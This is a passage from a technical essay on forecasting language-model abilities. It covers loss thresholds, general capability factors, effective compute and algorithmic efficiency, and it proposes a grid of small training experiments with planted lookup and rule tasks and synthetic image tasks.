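Wu and Lo also used the pattern for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. They report that this captured the later rise well on three benchmarks. But they had located each threshold from the full set of results. A forecaster working before the transition would not know where to stop fitting or when to expect the rise.

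### Dependence and prediction

A model's accuracy on a benchmark can depend entirely on its loss even if nobody knows the curve relating the two in advance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this when they use loss to compare model designs. They trained transformers with two arrangements of normalisation layers, and on several benchmarks accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs. A researcher can therefore prefer the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities that loss will bring.

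Using loss as the axis makes forecasting harder in one respect. If loss alone determines success, no low-compute experiment on the same corpus can reveal a transition early, because a small model shows the ability only after reaching the threshold loss. With the Chinchilla constants, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes at least 4 × 10^21 FLOPs at any model size, and reaching 2.1 takes at least 5.5 times as much. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.2 therefore has no direct evidence about a threshold at 2.1.

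The 2024 study similarly concludes that extrapolating from models with higher loss will not predict all emergent abilities. The shared threshold it reports, at a loss of 2.2, offers only limited help. If new tasks often had the same threshold as known ones, a forecaster could guess when the new abilities would appear, but two kinds of test are too few to establish that they do.

### One axis for each corpus

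The evidence favours a separate loss axis for each training corpus. Models trained on the same corpus mostly perform alike at equal loss, even when they differ in size, amount of training data or architecture. This supports an approximate form of claim 2, in which the exchange rate between parameters and data varies according to the loss law. It does not support claim 3, because benchmark curves have several shapes and some fall.

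Fine-tuned models are the clearest exception, since weight decay can change their order. Model structure may also matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some published models deviated from their curves, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which models that grew deeper during training had a different relationship between loss and accuracy.

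Narrow skills could be another exception because they contribute little to overall loss. Baherwani and colleagues found that small Pythia models of the same size differed in whether they had learned a copying task. The benchmarks in the 2024 study had between 508 and 14,042 questions, and averaging over so many could hide differences between random seeds.

The corpus is the larger problem for forecasts across several generations of models, because developers often change their training text and each change can shift benchmarks' curves by different amounts. A forecaster would then have to measure the curves again or find an axis that does not depend on the corpus.

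## General capability scores and effective compute

Forecasters who need a single axis for comparing several generations of models already use either a general capability score or effective compute. A general capability score summarises a finished model's results on many benchmarks. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become. The main weakness of pretraining loss as an axis is that it is measured on one particular corpus, and neither of these measures depends on such a loss.

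### Principal components

Researchers often calculate general scores with principal component analysis. Suppose four models take a maths test and a coding test.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Average | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% | +20 |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 50% | −20 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

On a chart with maths on one axis and coding on the other, these points lie mostly along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. Here that is the diagonal, so a model's position along it depends only on its average score. The second component is at right angles to the first and reflects the difference between the two scores. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, a measure of spread based on squared distances, and the second for 10%.

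Models 2 and 3 have the same general score, but each beats the other on one test. A component can therefore explain 90% of the variance even when the data contain the kind of rank reversal that claim 2 rules out.

With more benchmarks, researchers first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same spread. If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With five benchmarks and r = 0.71, it explains 77%. Factor analysis is a similar method that separates the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. The first component or factor is the general factor.

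### Predicting tasks from a few components

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components of benchmark scores to forecast performance on harder tasks. It analysed 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes with a similar training recipe). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores on eight benchmarks, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

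Within each family, a model's score on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues combined two relationships:

component score = θ × log(compute) + ν

log-odds of success on a task = β₁ × component 1 + β₂ × component 2 + β₃ × component 3 + constant

Each family has its own θ and ν for each component, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability or programming skill. The second formula's constants vary by task but not by family, so a researcher can fit it to models from many families at once. This helps because a single family usually has only three to five sizes, which may all fall on one side of a transition.

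With this larger set of models, performance on several tasks that others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict the upper part of these curves using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks.

These results support describing language models with a few dimensions, but not necessarily with just one. A family trained mainly on code can score high on the programming component and only modestly on the general one, so it may learn tasks in a different order from other families. The method also needs a model's benchmark scores, which don't exist before training. For a planned model, the forecaster has to extend the family's line, which shows the effect of total compute but not the rate at which data can substitute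 for parameters.

### One factor or several

Newer analyses disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Parallel analysis, a standard test that keeps only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size, did not support a second factor.

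The ten benchmarks may be too similar to reveal other factors. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten recent models a visual puzzle that involves completing a grid of shapes. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.68, so this is only weak evidence that visual reasoning lies outside the general factor.

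Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 narrower tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. Parallel analysis supported five factors. In a conventional factor analysis, the largest factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Models' scores on this factor also rose with parameter count (R² = 0.47), so Kearns considers it a proxy for model size.

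Kearns then allowed for guessing, converted the scores to log-odds and let model size influence the factors. The three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The conversion seems to have caused most of the change, because the figures were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) with log-odds but without the size term. So whether one factor dominates can depend on the units of the scores.

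Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the strongest general factor. One component explained 90% of the variance in scores among the 19 models tested on all five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems), HumanEval (a coding test) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions).

This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. One component then explained 77% of the variation.

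| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factor | Factors or components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | Nearly 80% | 3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Kearns | Models on a public leaderboard | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | 1 |

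### The decline of the general factor

Krakauer also found that one component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. In Krakauer's account, developers in the earlier period all took the same approach, training larger transformers on more data. They then began to specialise, using mixture-of-experts designs (which apply only part of the network to each token), long chains of reasoning, external tools and extra training on code.

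For four models released from September 2024 onwards, the share on a set of four benchmarks was 64%. A second component seemed to separate models that reason at length from those that rely on recall, but four models are too few to test for significance. In every group large enough to test, the second component was no stronger than would be expected by chance.

The fall from 92% to 77% could also have happened simply because the later models differ less in general ability. Suppose that differences in general ability contribute nine times as much variance to each benchmark as everything else does. The correlations between benchmarks are then 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks explains 92% of the variance. If a later group of models differs only half as much in general ability, the ratio drops from 9 to 2.25, the correlations to 0.69 and the explained share to 75%, even though the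 benchmarks depend on ability in the same way as before. The later models may differ less because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models near the top of a benchmark have little room to differ.

Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average over all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets negative correlations as trade-offs between skills. But the general component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, and deviations from an average sum to zero. For five equally variable benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The pairs that remained positive are more informative. MATH and the science questions had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and coding had a correlation of 0.53, which suggests two groups of skills beneath the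 general factor.

### Epoch's common scale

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, and those benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

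score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no test in common can be compared through other models whose scores link their tests. The predicted scores depend only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

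This is the formula in claim 3 with a logistic curve, where ability takes the place of log R, difficulty is the threshold and a steeper slope means a narrower transition. But R comes from a training run's resources, while ability comes from the scores it is supposed to explain. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model's abilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. This is a good fit, but the curve was shifted and stretched separately for each benchmark, and the abilities were estimated partly from the same scores.

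The errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software and worse than predicted on a test of identifying places from images. Several Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second component that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

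Epoch AI's published index values are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Its September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167.

### What a dominant factor leaves open

A dominant factor, like a strong correlation, is weak evidence for claim 2 because it can appear even when tasks depend on resources in different proportions. Suppose scores on one task rise with the logarithm of N²·D and scores on another rise with the logarithm of N·D². Doubling the data then raises the score as much as multiplying the parameters by 1.4 on the first task and by four on the second. If log N and log D vary equally and independently across models, the two scores still have a correlation of 0.8, and one component explains 90% of the variance. If log N and log D have a correlation of 0.9 because developers raise both together, one component explains 99%.

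A general factor also doesn't require a single underlying ability. Krakauer cites a theory proposed by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark requires 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks will share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. One component would then explain about 68% of the variance across five such benchmarks, even though the skills are unrelated.

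Finding several factors doesn't refute claim 2 either. Two models with the same N and D can score differently because one trained on more code, and a factor analysis of public models includes such differences. Measuring exchange rates requires knowing which resources changed between models. The general factor only summarizes the models' scores, so it can't show whether more data, more parameters or a better corpus caused a transition.

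### Effective compute

Effective compute is instead based on inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A new method that needs a quarter of the compute is therefore four times as efficient. For example, they report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

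In the simplest model, capability depends only on the product

effective compute = A × training compute

where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method. A model trained with 10^24 FLOPs and an A of 6 should perform like one that used 6 × 10^24 FLOPs with the reference method.

Ho and colleagues used this model to estimate algorithmic progress from their ability scores. They assumed that

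ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms. Setting b = k × ln A turns the right-hand side into k × ln(A × training compute), so ability depends only on effective compute. They measured k from three Llama families, with four models each, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so A grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate depends heavily on k, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

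Effective compute does not represent parameters and data separately. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, so Chinchilla's better split of that compute between parameters and data has to appear as a higher A. Forecasting with effective compute therefore assumes that developers will split their compute about as well as the reference models did, or that the forecaster can predict how the split will improve.

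### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The product also requires A to be the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training transformers and LSTMs, the older sequential design, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3. They needed 29 times as much to reach 4.4, which takes more compute with either design, so the advantage of transformers grew with scale.

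Most other changes behaved more like a fixed multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several later improvements, including newer activation functions and position encodings, and found almost no difference in how they scaled. The gains from separate changes also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains from all the changes they tested gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

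Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain since LSTMs of about 3,360-fold.

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Other changes, which don't depend on scale | 2.6 |

At small scale, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold, even including other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested. An earlier analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which did not separate small and large scales, estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

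The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it depends on trends in very small models continuing at far larger amounts of compute. Researchers have also spent less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues note that better settings could narrow the gap. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is enough to show that a single multiplier doesn't fit even across the range they tested.

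### A gain of ten at large scale

Suppose an innovation has no effect at 10^18 FLOPs but makes training ten times as efficient at 10^24 FLOPs, with the gain rising in between in proportion to compute to the power of 1/6.

| Compute used with the new method | Actual gain | Old-method compute with equal performance | Prediction if A = 10 | Prediction if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
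| 10^21 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 10 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^24 |

No value of A gives the right answer at both 10^18 and 10^24 FLOPs. A laboratory that tested the innovation only at 10^18 would discard it. A forecaster who measured it only at 10^24 would expect a new model with 10^18 FLOPs to beat an old one with 5 × 10^18, but the old model would win.

This rules out a constant multiplier but not a single axis. The third column still gives one number for each model, and that number could determine success on every task. A forecaster would only need to know the gain at each scale as well as the amount of compute.

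A gain that differs between tasks would be a more serious problem. If a new training corpus made models ten times as efficient at learning to code but had no effect on translation, each task would need its own A. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared corpora, the best one depended on the benchmark, which suggests that such cases are common. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for better algorithms to improve the skills useful for AI research more than those that matter for the wider economy.

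The choice of reference method also affects how fast A appears to grow. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because larger models gain more from the transformer design, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2. The 63% growth depends on the yearly increase in compute, so a forecaster who adds it to future growth in compute is assuming that compute will keep growing.

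### The case for a rough index

These objections matter less to a forecaster who only wants to predict how the best models will do on average. The best models in any year are usually close to the largest, so the forecaster only needs to know the gain at that scale. In the invented example, if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report for notable models, the innovation's gain grows by a factor of 1.27 a year, and effective compute grows 5.2-fold. A forecaster who wrongly attributed the 1.27 to a steady flow of new discoveries would still predict the right total. But if compute stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too, and after five years the forecast would overestimate effective compute by a factor of 3.2.

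Averaging over benchmarks also reduces the effect of specialisation and measurement error. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. Ability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

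They also found that a straight line fitted to the best models' abilities up to September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress only slightly. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model, a type that had barely existed before. An aggregate forecast can therefore stay fairly accurate despite a large change in training methods, at least over one year.

The same method is much less reliable at estimating a new task's threshold. When almost every model scores near zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit the scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues suspected that this had led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. One of the hardest in their ranking was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026),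 the best score was about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points a year, close to its usual rate.

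## Experiments on language and perception that would test the claim

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that varied one resource or let several change together. A stronger test would train models at every combination of several model sizes and dataset sizes, and include tasks where a shared effective resource is likely to fail as a predictor. The design proposed below is new, but it borrows several parts from published experiments.

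### Why public checkpoints are not enough

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so anyone can track when its abilities appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that different models learned tasks in a similar order when a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy. Of 76 composite tasks, 54 were learned no earlier than the simpler tasks they combine. But the order was much less similar across models when the threshold was relative to each model's own best score.

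*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) re-examined the public part of these data, which covers four training runs: Pythia-6.9B, Amber-7B, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. The runs differ in several ways at once, including size, training recipe and checkpoint spacing. Three of the four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the data contain little information about the effect of parameter count (N).

Wang tested whether models agree more often on the order of a composite task and a simpler task when the simpler task is a component of the composite than when it is unrelated. Agreement was 2.9 percentage points higher for the related pairs when Wang ranked tasks by average accuracy over training, but 6.8 points lower when Wang ranked them by the moment of steepest improvement. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

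The tasks also caused problems. Six of the 20 composites in the main analysis were equivalent to simpler tasks. For example, taking the first letter of a one-letter input and lowercasing it is the same as lowercasing the input. One OLMo-2 checkpoint scored 81% on giving a word's first letter as a capital but only 7% on giving its first letter. Wang traces this gap to the simpler task's stricter answer format.

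*Coupled Scaling* is a single-author preprint, but its main warning follows from the choice of models and doesn't depend on the statistics. No analysis of these four runs could separate the effects of size, data and training recipe.

Wang also proposes testing at least two combinations of architecture and training method on each of two families of tasks. Measurements of small networks' internal activity would have to predict which combination improves faster on each family. This test compares learning systems, whereas claim 2 is about how resources trade off within one system. For both, researchers need to choose their measurements and analysis before they see the results.

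### How to date a transition

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, measured when models reach several stages in learning to follow definitions in a prompt. Each prompt defines four endings for invented words, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must supply the missing one. The correct form of "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

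They measured the share of correct answers at each checkpoint. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares against the logarithm of the number of training tokens and found where the curve crossed a fixed level. They repeated the fit 300 times with resampled questions to get 95% intervals.

| Ability and level | OLMo-2-7B, billions of tokens | OLMo-2-13B, billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the new word (85%) | 11 (10 to 12) | Not reported |
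| Give the first ending (70%) | 76 (66 to 88) | 34 |
| Write a combination shown in the prompt (50%) | 224 (143 to 293) | 174 (130 to 368) |
| Give the second ending (70%) | 338 (254 to 480) | 245 |
| Choose the unseen combination from four (25%) | 1,464 (1,270 to 1,675) | 1,825 (1,480 to 2,307) |
| Write the unseen combination (15%) | 3,586 (3,286 to 4,020) | About 8,400, extrapolated |

If a single variable, R = N^a D^b, predicted when all these abilities appear, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters would multiply every date by the same factor. The factor is 0.45 for the first ending and 1.25 for choosing the unseen combination, so the larger model gained the first ability earlier and the second later. This is only weak evidence against claim 2, because each size has only one training run. The intervals cover the choice of test questions but not the random seed, three of the larger model's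 dates have no interval, and the intervals for choosing the unseen combination overlap.

When an ability appears in training also depends on the task's format. When Yang and colleagues replaced the invented words with short codes, OLMo-2-7B began choosing the unseen combination more often than chance after 143 billion training tokens instead of 1,464 billion. The order in which the abilities appeared also changed, so a fair test has to present each task in more than one format.

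Even an accurate date doesn't give an exponent. If the loss on a task is L∞ + C x^(−α), where x is the resource, Wang shows that it reaches a level ε at

x = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α)

A change in the exponent α, the initial gap C or the floor L∞ can shift the date. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling C makes the date four times as late. Two tasks can therefore have very different thresholds but the same exponent, as claim 2 allows. Experiments need several model sizes and several amounts of data to separate the effect of the exponent from the effects of C and L∞.

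### The grid for language

The proposed experiment trains transformers with 10, 30, 100 and 300 million parameters, each on 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion tokens from one fixed corpus, which makes 16 combinations. Tokens per parameter range from 1 to 1,000, wide enough to distinguish N·D from N·D². Lourie and colleagues similarly expect a few well-separated sizes to be more informative than many close together.

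Each combination needs its own complete training run, in which the learning rate falls towards the end. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run cannot replace it, because its learning rate is still high. When Lourie and colleagues added learning rate decay to their small-scale experiments, the squared error of their loss predictions for a larger model fell by 98%.

Runs in the main grid use each token only once. Additional runs would make four passes over the 0.3-billion-token and 1-billion-token samples, so that the number of training steps varies separately from the amount of unique data. This would add a third column to the sensitivity table.

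The smallest models also need a small vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 256, the token embedding table alone would have 12.8 million parameters, more than the entire smallest model. A vocabulary of 10,000 would reduce this to 2.6 million.

### Planted tasks

The experiment would use about six natural benchmarks and a set of planted tasks, which are invented problems mixed into the corpus at a known rate. The planted tasks are needed because researchers don't control how much of the corpus is relevant to each natural benchmark. The benchmarks would be easier than exams such as MMLU, on which models this small would stay near chance.

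Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that this kind of experiment can work. They trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, including sentences comparing countries by area. They used three seeds per setting and examined which strategy best predicted the models' answers.

| Share of task text | Task tokens | Result |
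|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | The models never learned to compare areas |
| 0.01% | 110,000 | The models never learned to compare areas |
| 0.1% | 1.1 million | Correct comparisons began to appear after about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | 11 million | Correct comparisons appeared within the first 1,000 steps |

The total amount of text was fixed, so this experiment can't show whether the models needed a minimum share of task text or a minimum number of task tokens. In the proposed grid, planted tasks would make up 0.03%, 0.1% or 0.3% of the text. A model would train on 3 million task tokens at 0.3% of 1 billion tokens, 0.1% of 3 billion or 0.03% of 10 billion. If only the number of task tokens matters, models of the same size should do about equally well in all three cases.

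The planted tasks would come from two families that probably need different resources:

- **Lookups** ask for invented facts, such as the town where an invented person lives. Deeper versions chain two or three facts, such as the mayor of that person's town. Storing facts takes up space in the network, so size may matter most.
- **Rules** combine invented symbols according to a hidden operation, such as addition modulo 23. Deeper versions apply the operation two or three times. The network has to find a pattern, so the number of examples may matter most.

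Two families, three depths and three shares give 18 planted tasks, which together make up about 2.6% of the text. The test questions for rules and chained lookups use combinations that never occur in training. Each task has its own invented words, to limit how much practice on one task helps with another.

Chan and colleagues also found that their models relied on shortcuts before they learned to compare areas. At first the models chose the country mentioned more often in the training text, which gave some right answers because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. The planted tasks should therefore mention all names equally often and put the correct answer in each position equally often.

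Rare, deep tasks may be the most revealing. In regression experiments by Huang and colleagues, small networks did not learn low-utility features even with much longer training. If planted tasks behave the same way, more data will stop compensating for small size on rare, deep tasks but will still compensate for it on common ones. The exchange rate between data and size would then depend on how common and how deep a task is, and claim 2 would fail.

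Including tasks with a known limit on performance would also help. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes an algorithm for generating text with a repeated pattern. Researchers can separately set how often the opening of the pattern recurs (frequency) and how often the expected word follows it (reliability). With a reliability of 80%, no model can correctly predict that word more than 80% of the time, which makes the task closer to perception.

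### The cost of the language experiment

By the usual estimate, C = 6ND, the compute for the grid is

6 × (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.1 + 0.3) × 10^9 × (0.3 + 1 + 3 + 10) × 10^9 ≈ 3.8 × 10^19 FLOPs

for each seed, and nearly half of that goes to the largest run. Five seeds take 1.9 × 10^20. A processor sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish them in about five and a half days. The other parts of the experiment cost more than this central grid.

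| Part of the experiment | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Full grid, five seeds | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| 15 more seeds for the two smallest sizes | 0.5 × 10^20 |
| Four passes over the two smallest samples, five seeds | 0.7 × 10^20 |
| Tuning: 256 settings for each size, on 0.3 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Two larger models for testing predictions, five seeds | 6.0 × 10^20 |
| Full grid on a second corpus, five seeds | 1.9 × 10^20 |
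| Full grid and tuning for a second architecture | 3.9 × 10^20 |
| Total | 1.7 × 10^21 |

The total is less than half of the 4 × 10^21 FLOPs that one model would need to reach a loss of 2.2 under the corrected Chinchilla constants.

Tuning is the least certain item. The figure of 256 settings comes from Lourie and colleagues, but trying that many for all 16 combinations would take 9.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 50 times as much as the five-seed grid. The table assumes that settings chosen on 0.3 billion tokens also suit longer runs, which may not be true. Spot checks at 10 billion tokens would be feasible for the smallest models. Without them, poor tuning in one part of the grid could be mistaken for a real difference in how tasks respond to data.

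### The same test on images

Images would test the claim in ways that text and arithmetic can't. An image network receives continuous values and rarely receives exactly the same input twice, whereas an arithmetic network receives a fixed set of symbols. There is also no exact rule for naming the object in a photograph, as there is for modular addition, and some images are too ambiguous for any network to classify reliably.

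When a task is ambiguous, researchers should set the threshold for learning it halfway between chance and the best possible accuracy. Suppose two classes of image differ only in brightness, with averages of +1 and −1, and random noise is added to each image. The best possible accuracy is about 98% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 84% if it is 1 and 69% if it is 2. With a fixed threshold of 80%, even a perfect network would not count as having learned the last task. The halfway threshold for that task is about 60%. Researchers can calculate the best possible accuracy if they generate the images themselves.

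The experiment would start from a simple task with 10 classes, little noise and one attribute to identify. It would then change one feature at a time:

- the number of classes, to 100 and 1,000
- the amount of noise, to two higher levels
- the number of attributes to combine, such as shape, colour, size and position, to two and four

This gives seven recognition tasks, in which the network names the attributes in an image, and seven generation tasks, in which it draws an image from a description. The generation tests would use combinations of attributes that never appeared together in training. To add noise to the generation tasks, a fixed share of training descriptions would name the wrong attribute. If 10% did, a network that reproduced the training data perfectly would draw the right attribute 90% of the time. As in the language experiment, the artificial images would be mixed with natural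 ones, here ordinary photographs.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports that the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly in diffusion models, because success depended on the product of the success rates for the separate concepts. Under that rule, a network that gets each of four attributes right 70% of the time draws all four correctly 24% of the time, and at 90% this rises to 66%. Combinations involving rarer concepts also took considerably more training. The experiment should therefore score each attribute separately as well as the complete image.

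*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025) adds that features spanning a larger part of an image or text need more data to learn. Generated images and text became coherent over longer stretches as either the dataset or the training time grew. This suggests that local details have lower thresholds than overall structure, but it doesn't show whether data and training time trade off at the same rate for local details as for overall structure. Training models on a grid of dataset sizes and training times would test this.

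If each image is divided into 64 patches and each patch counts as a token, the same token counts correspond to between 4.7 million and 156 million images. Recognition and generation would then each need 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs for five seeds, plus a similar amount for tuning. The tasks can be compared even though a patch and a word are not equivalent units of data, because changing the unit multiplies D by a constant, which moves every threshold but leaves the exponent ratio unchanged.

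### Predicting tasks left out of the fit

To test claim 2, researchers would estimate the exchange rate on some tasks and use it to predict others:

1. Fit R to the lookup tasks in three forms: a product of powers, a sum of penalties like the loss law, and a bottleneck. Keep the form that best predicts combinations of size and data left out of the fit.
2. Fix its constants. For each rule task, use only the four model sizes trained on 1 billion tokens to find the threshold.
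3. Predict that task's success for the other 12 combinations in the grid.
4. Repeat the process in the other direction, from rules to lookups, and then for the natural benchmarks and images. For images, carry over only the exponent ratio.

A wrong exchange rate would be easy to detect. Suppose the lookup tasks give an exponent ratio of 1, but the true ratio for a rule task is 1.5. Raising the data from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens would then reduce the required model size 32-fold rather than the predicted 10-fold. The error is a factor of 3.2, about one step in the grid's model sizes.

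A further test at larger scale would compare a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens with a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Training each model takes 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, so if training compute alone determines performance, they should tie on every task. If performance depends on a shared R with a higher exponent for data, the smaller model should score higher on every task where scores are still rising. If each model scores clearly higher on some of these tasks, no shared R can explain the result. Researchers should publish their predictions before training either model.

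Researchers can also test whether the rows of the sensitivity table follow one shared pattern (rank 1) or need two (rank 2). With 24 language tasks and three resources, the table has 72 entries. A rank-1 table has 26 adjustable constants and a rank-2 table has 50, so rank 2 always fits the original data at least as well. The comparison should therefore use combinations left out of the fit. If rank 2 predicts those clearly better, the tasks don't share one R.

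A prediction can be accurate without improving on simpler methods. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give useful baselines in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a network to predict language models' later accuracy on 66 benchmarks from the first 20% of a training run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future loss. The network also predicted accuracy on 13 tasks withheld from its training, but it used their early scores from the run it was predicting. Any proposed R should at least beat average loss and the trivial forecast that each task will have its usual score.

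### Scoring and failed runs

Each task needs two scores, accuracy and a continuous measure such as the loss on the correct answer. If R alone determines performance, models with equal R must have equal scores on both. The two scores' curves can differ in shape, but they must give the same exponent ratio. A ratio that changes with the score would count against even claim 1. Separate scores can also reveal progress before accuracy rises above chance. In OLMo-2-7B, Yang and colleagues found that the requested meaning became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, long before the model's accuracy exceeded chance.

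Testing Claim 3 requires especially precise scores, because different S-shaped curves are hard to tell apart. That precision takes about 10,000 test questions, which researchers can produce for generated tasks. They would fit the common curve to some tasks, then use only the start of each remaining task's curve to predict the rest of that curve.

The grid may be too coarse for this. If N and D have equal exponents, its 16 combinations give only about seven distinct values of R, each roughly three times the one before. A sharp transition could fall entirely between two of them. Once researchers have located the thresholds with the grid, they should train more models at intermediate sizes near them.

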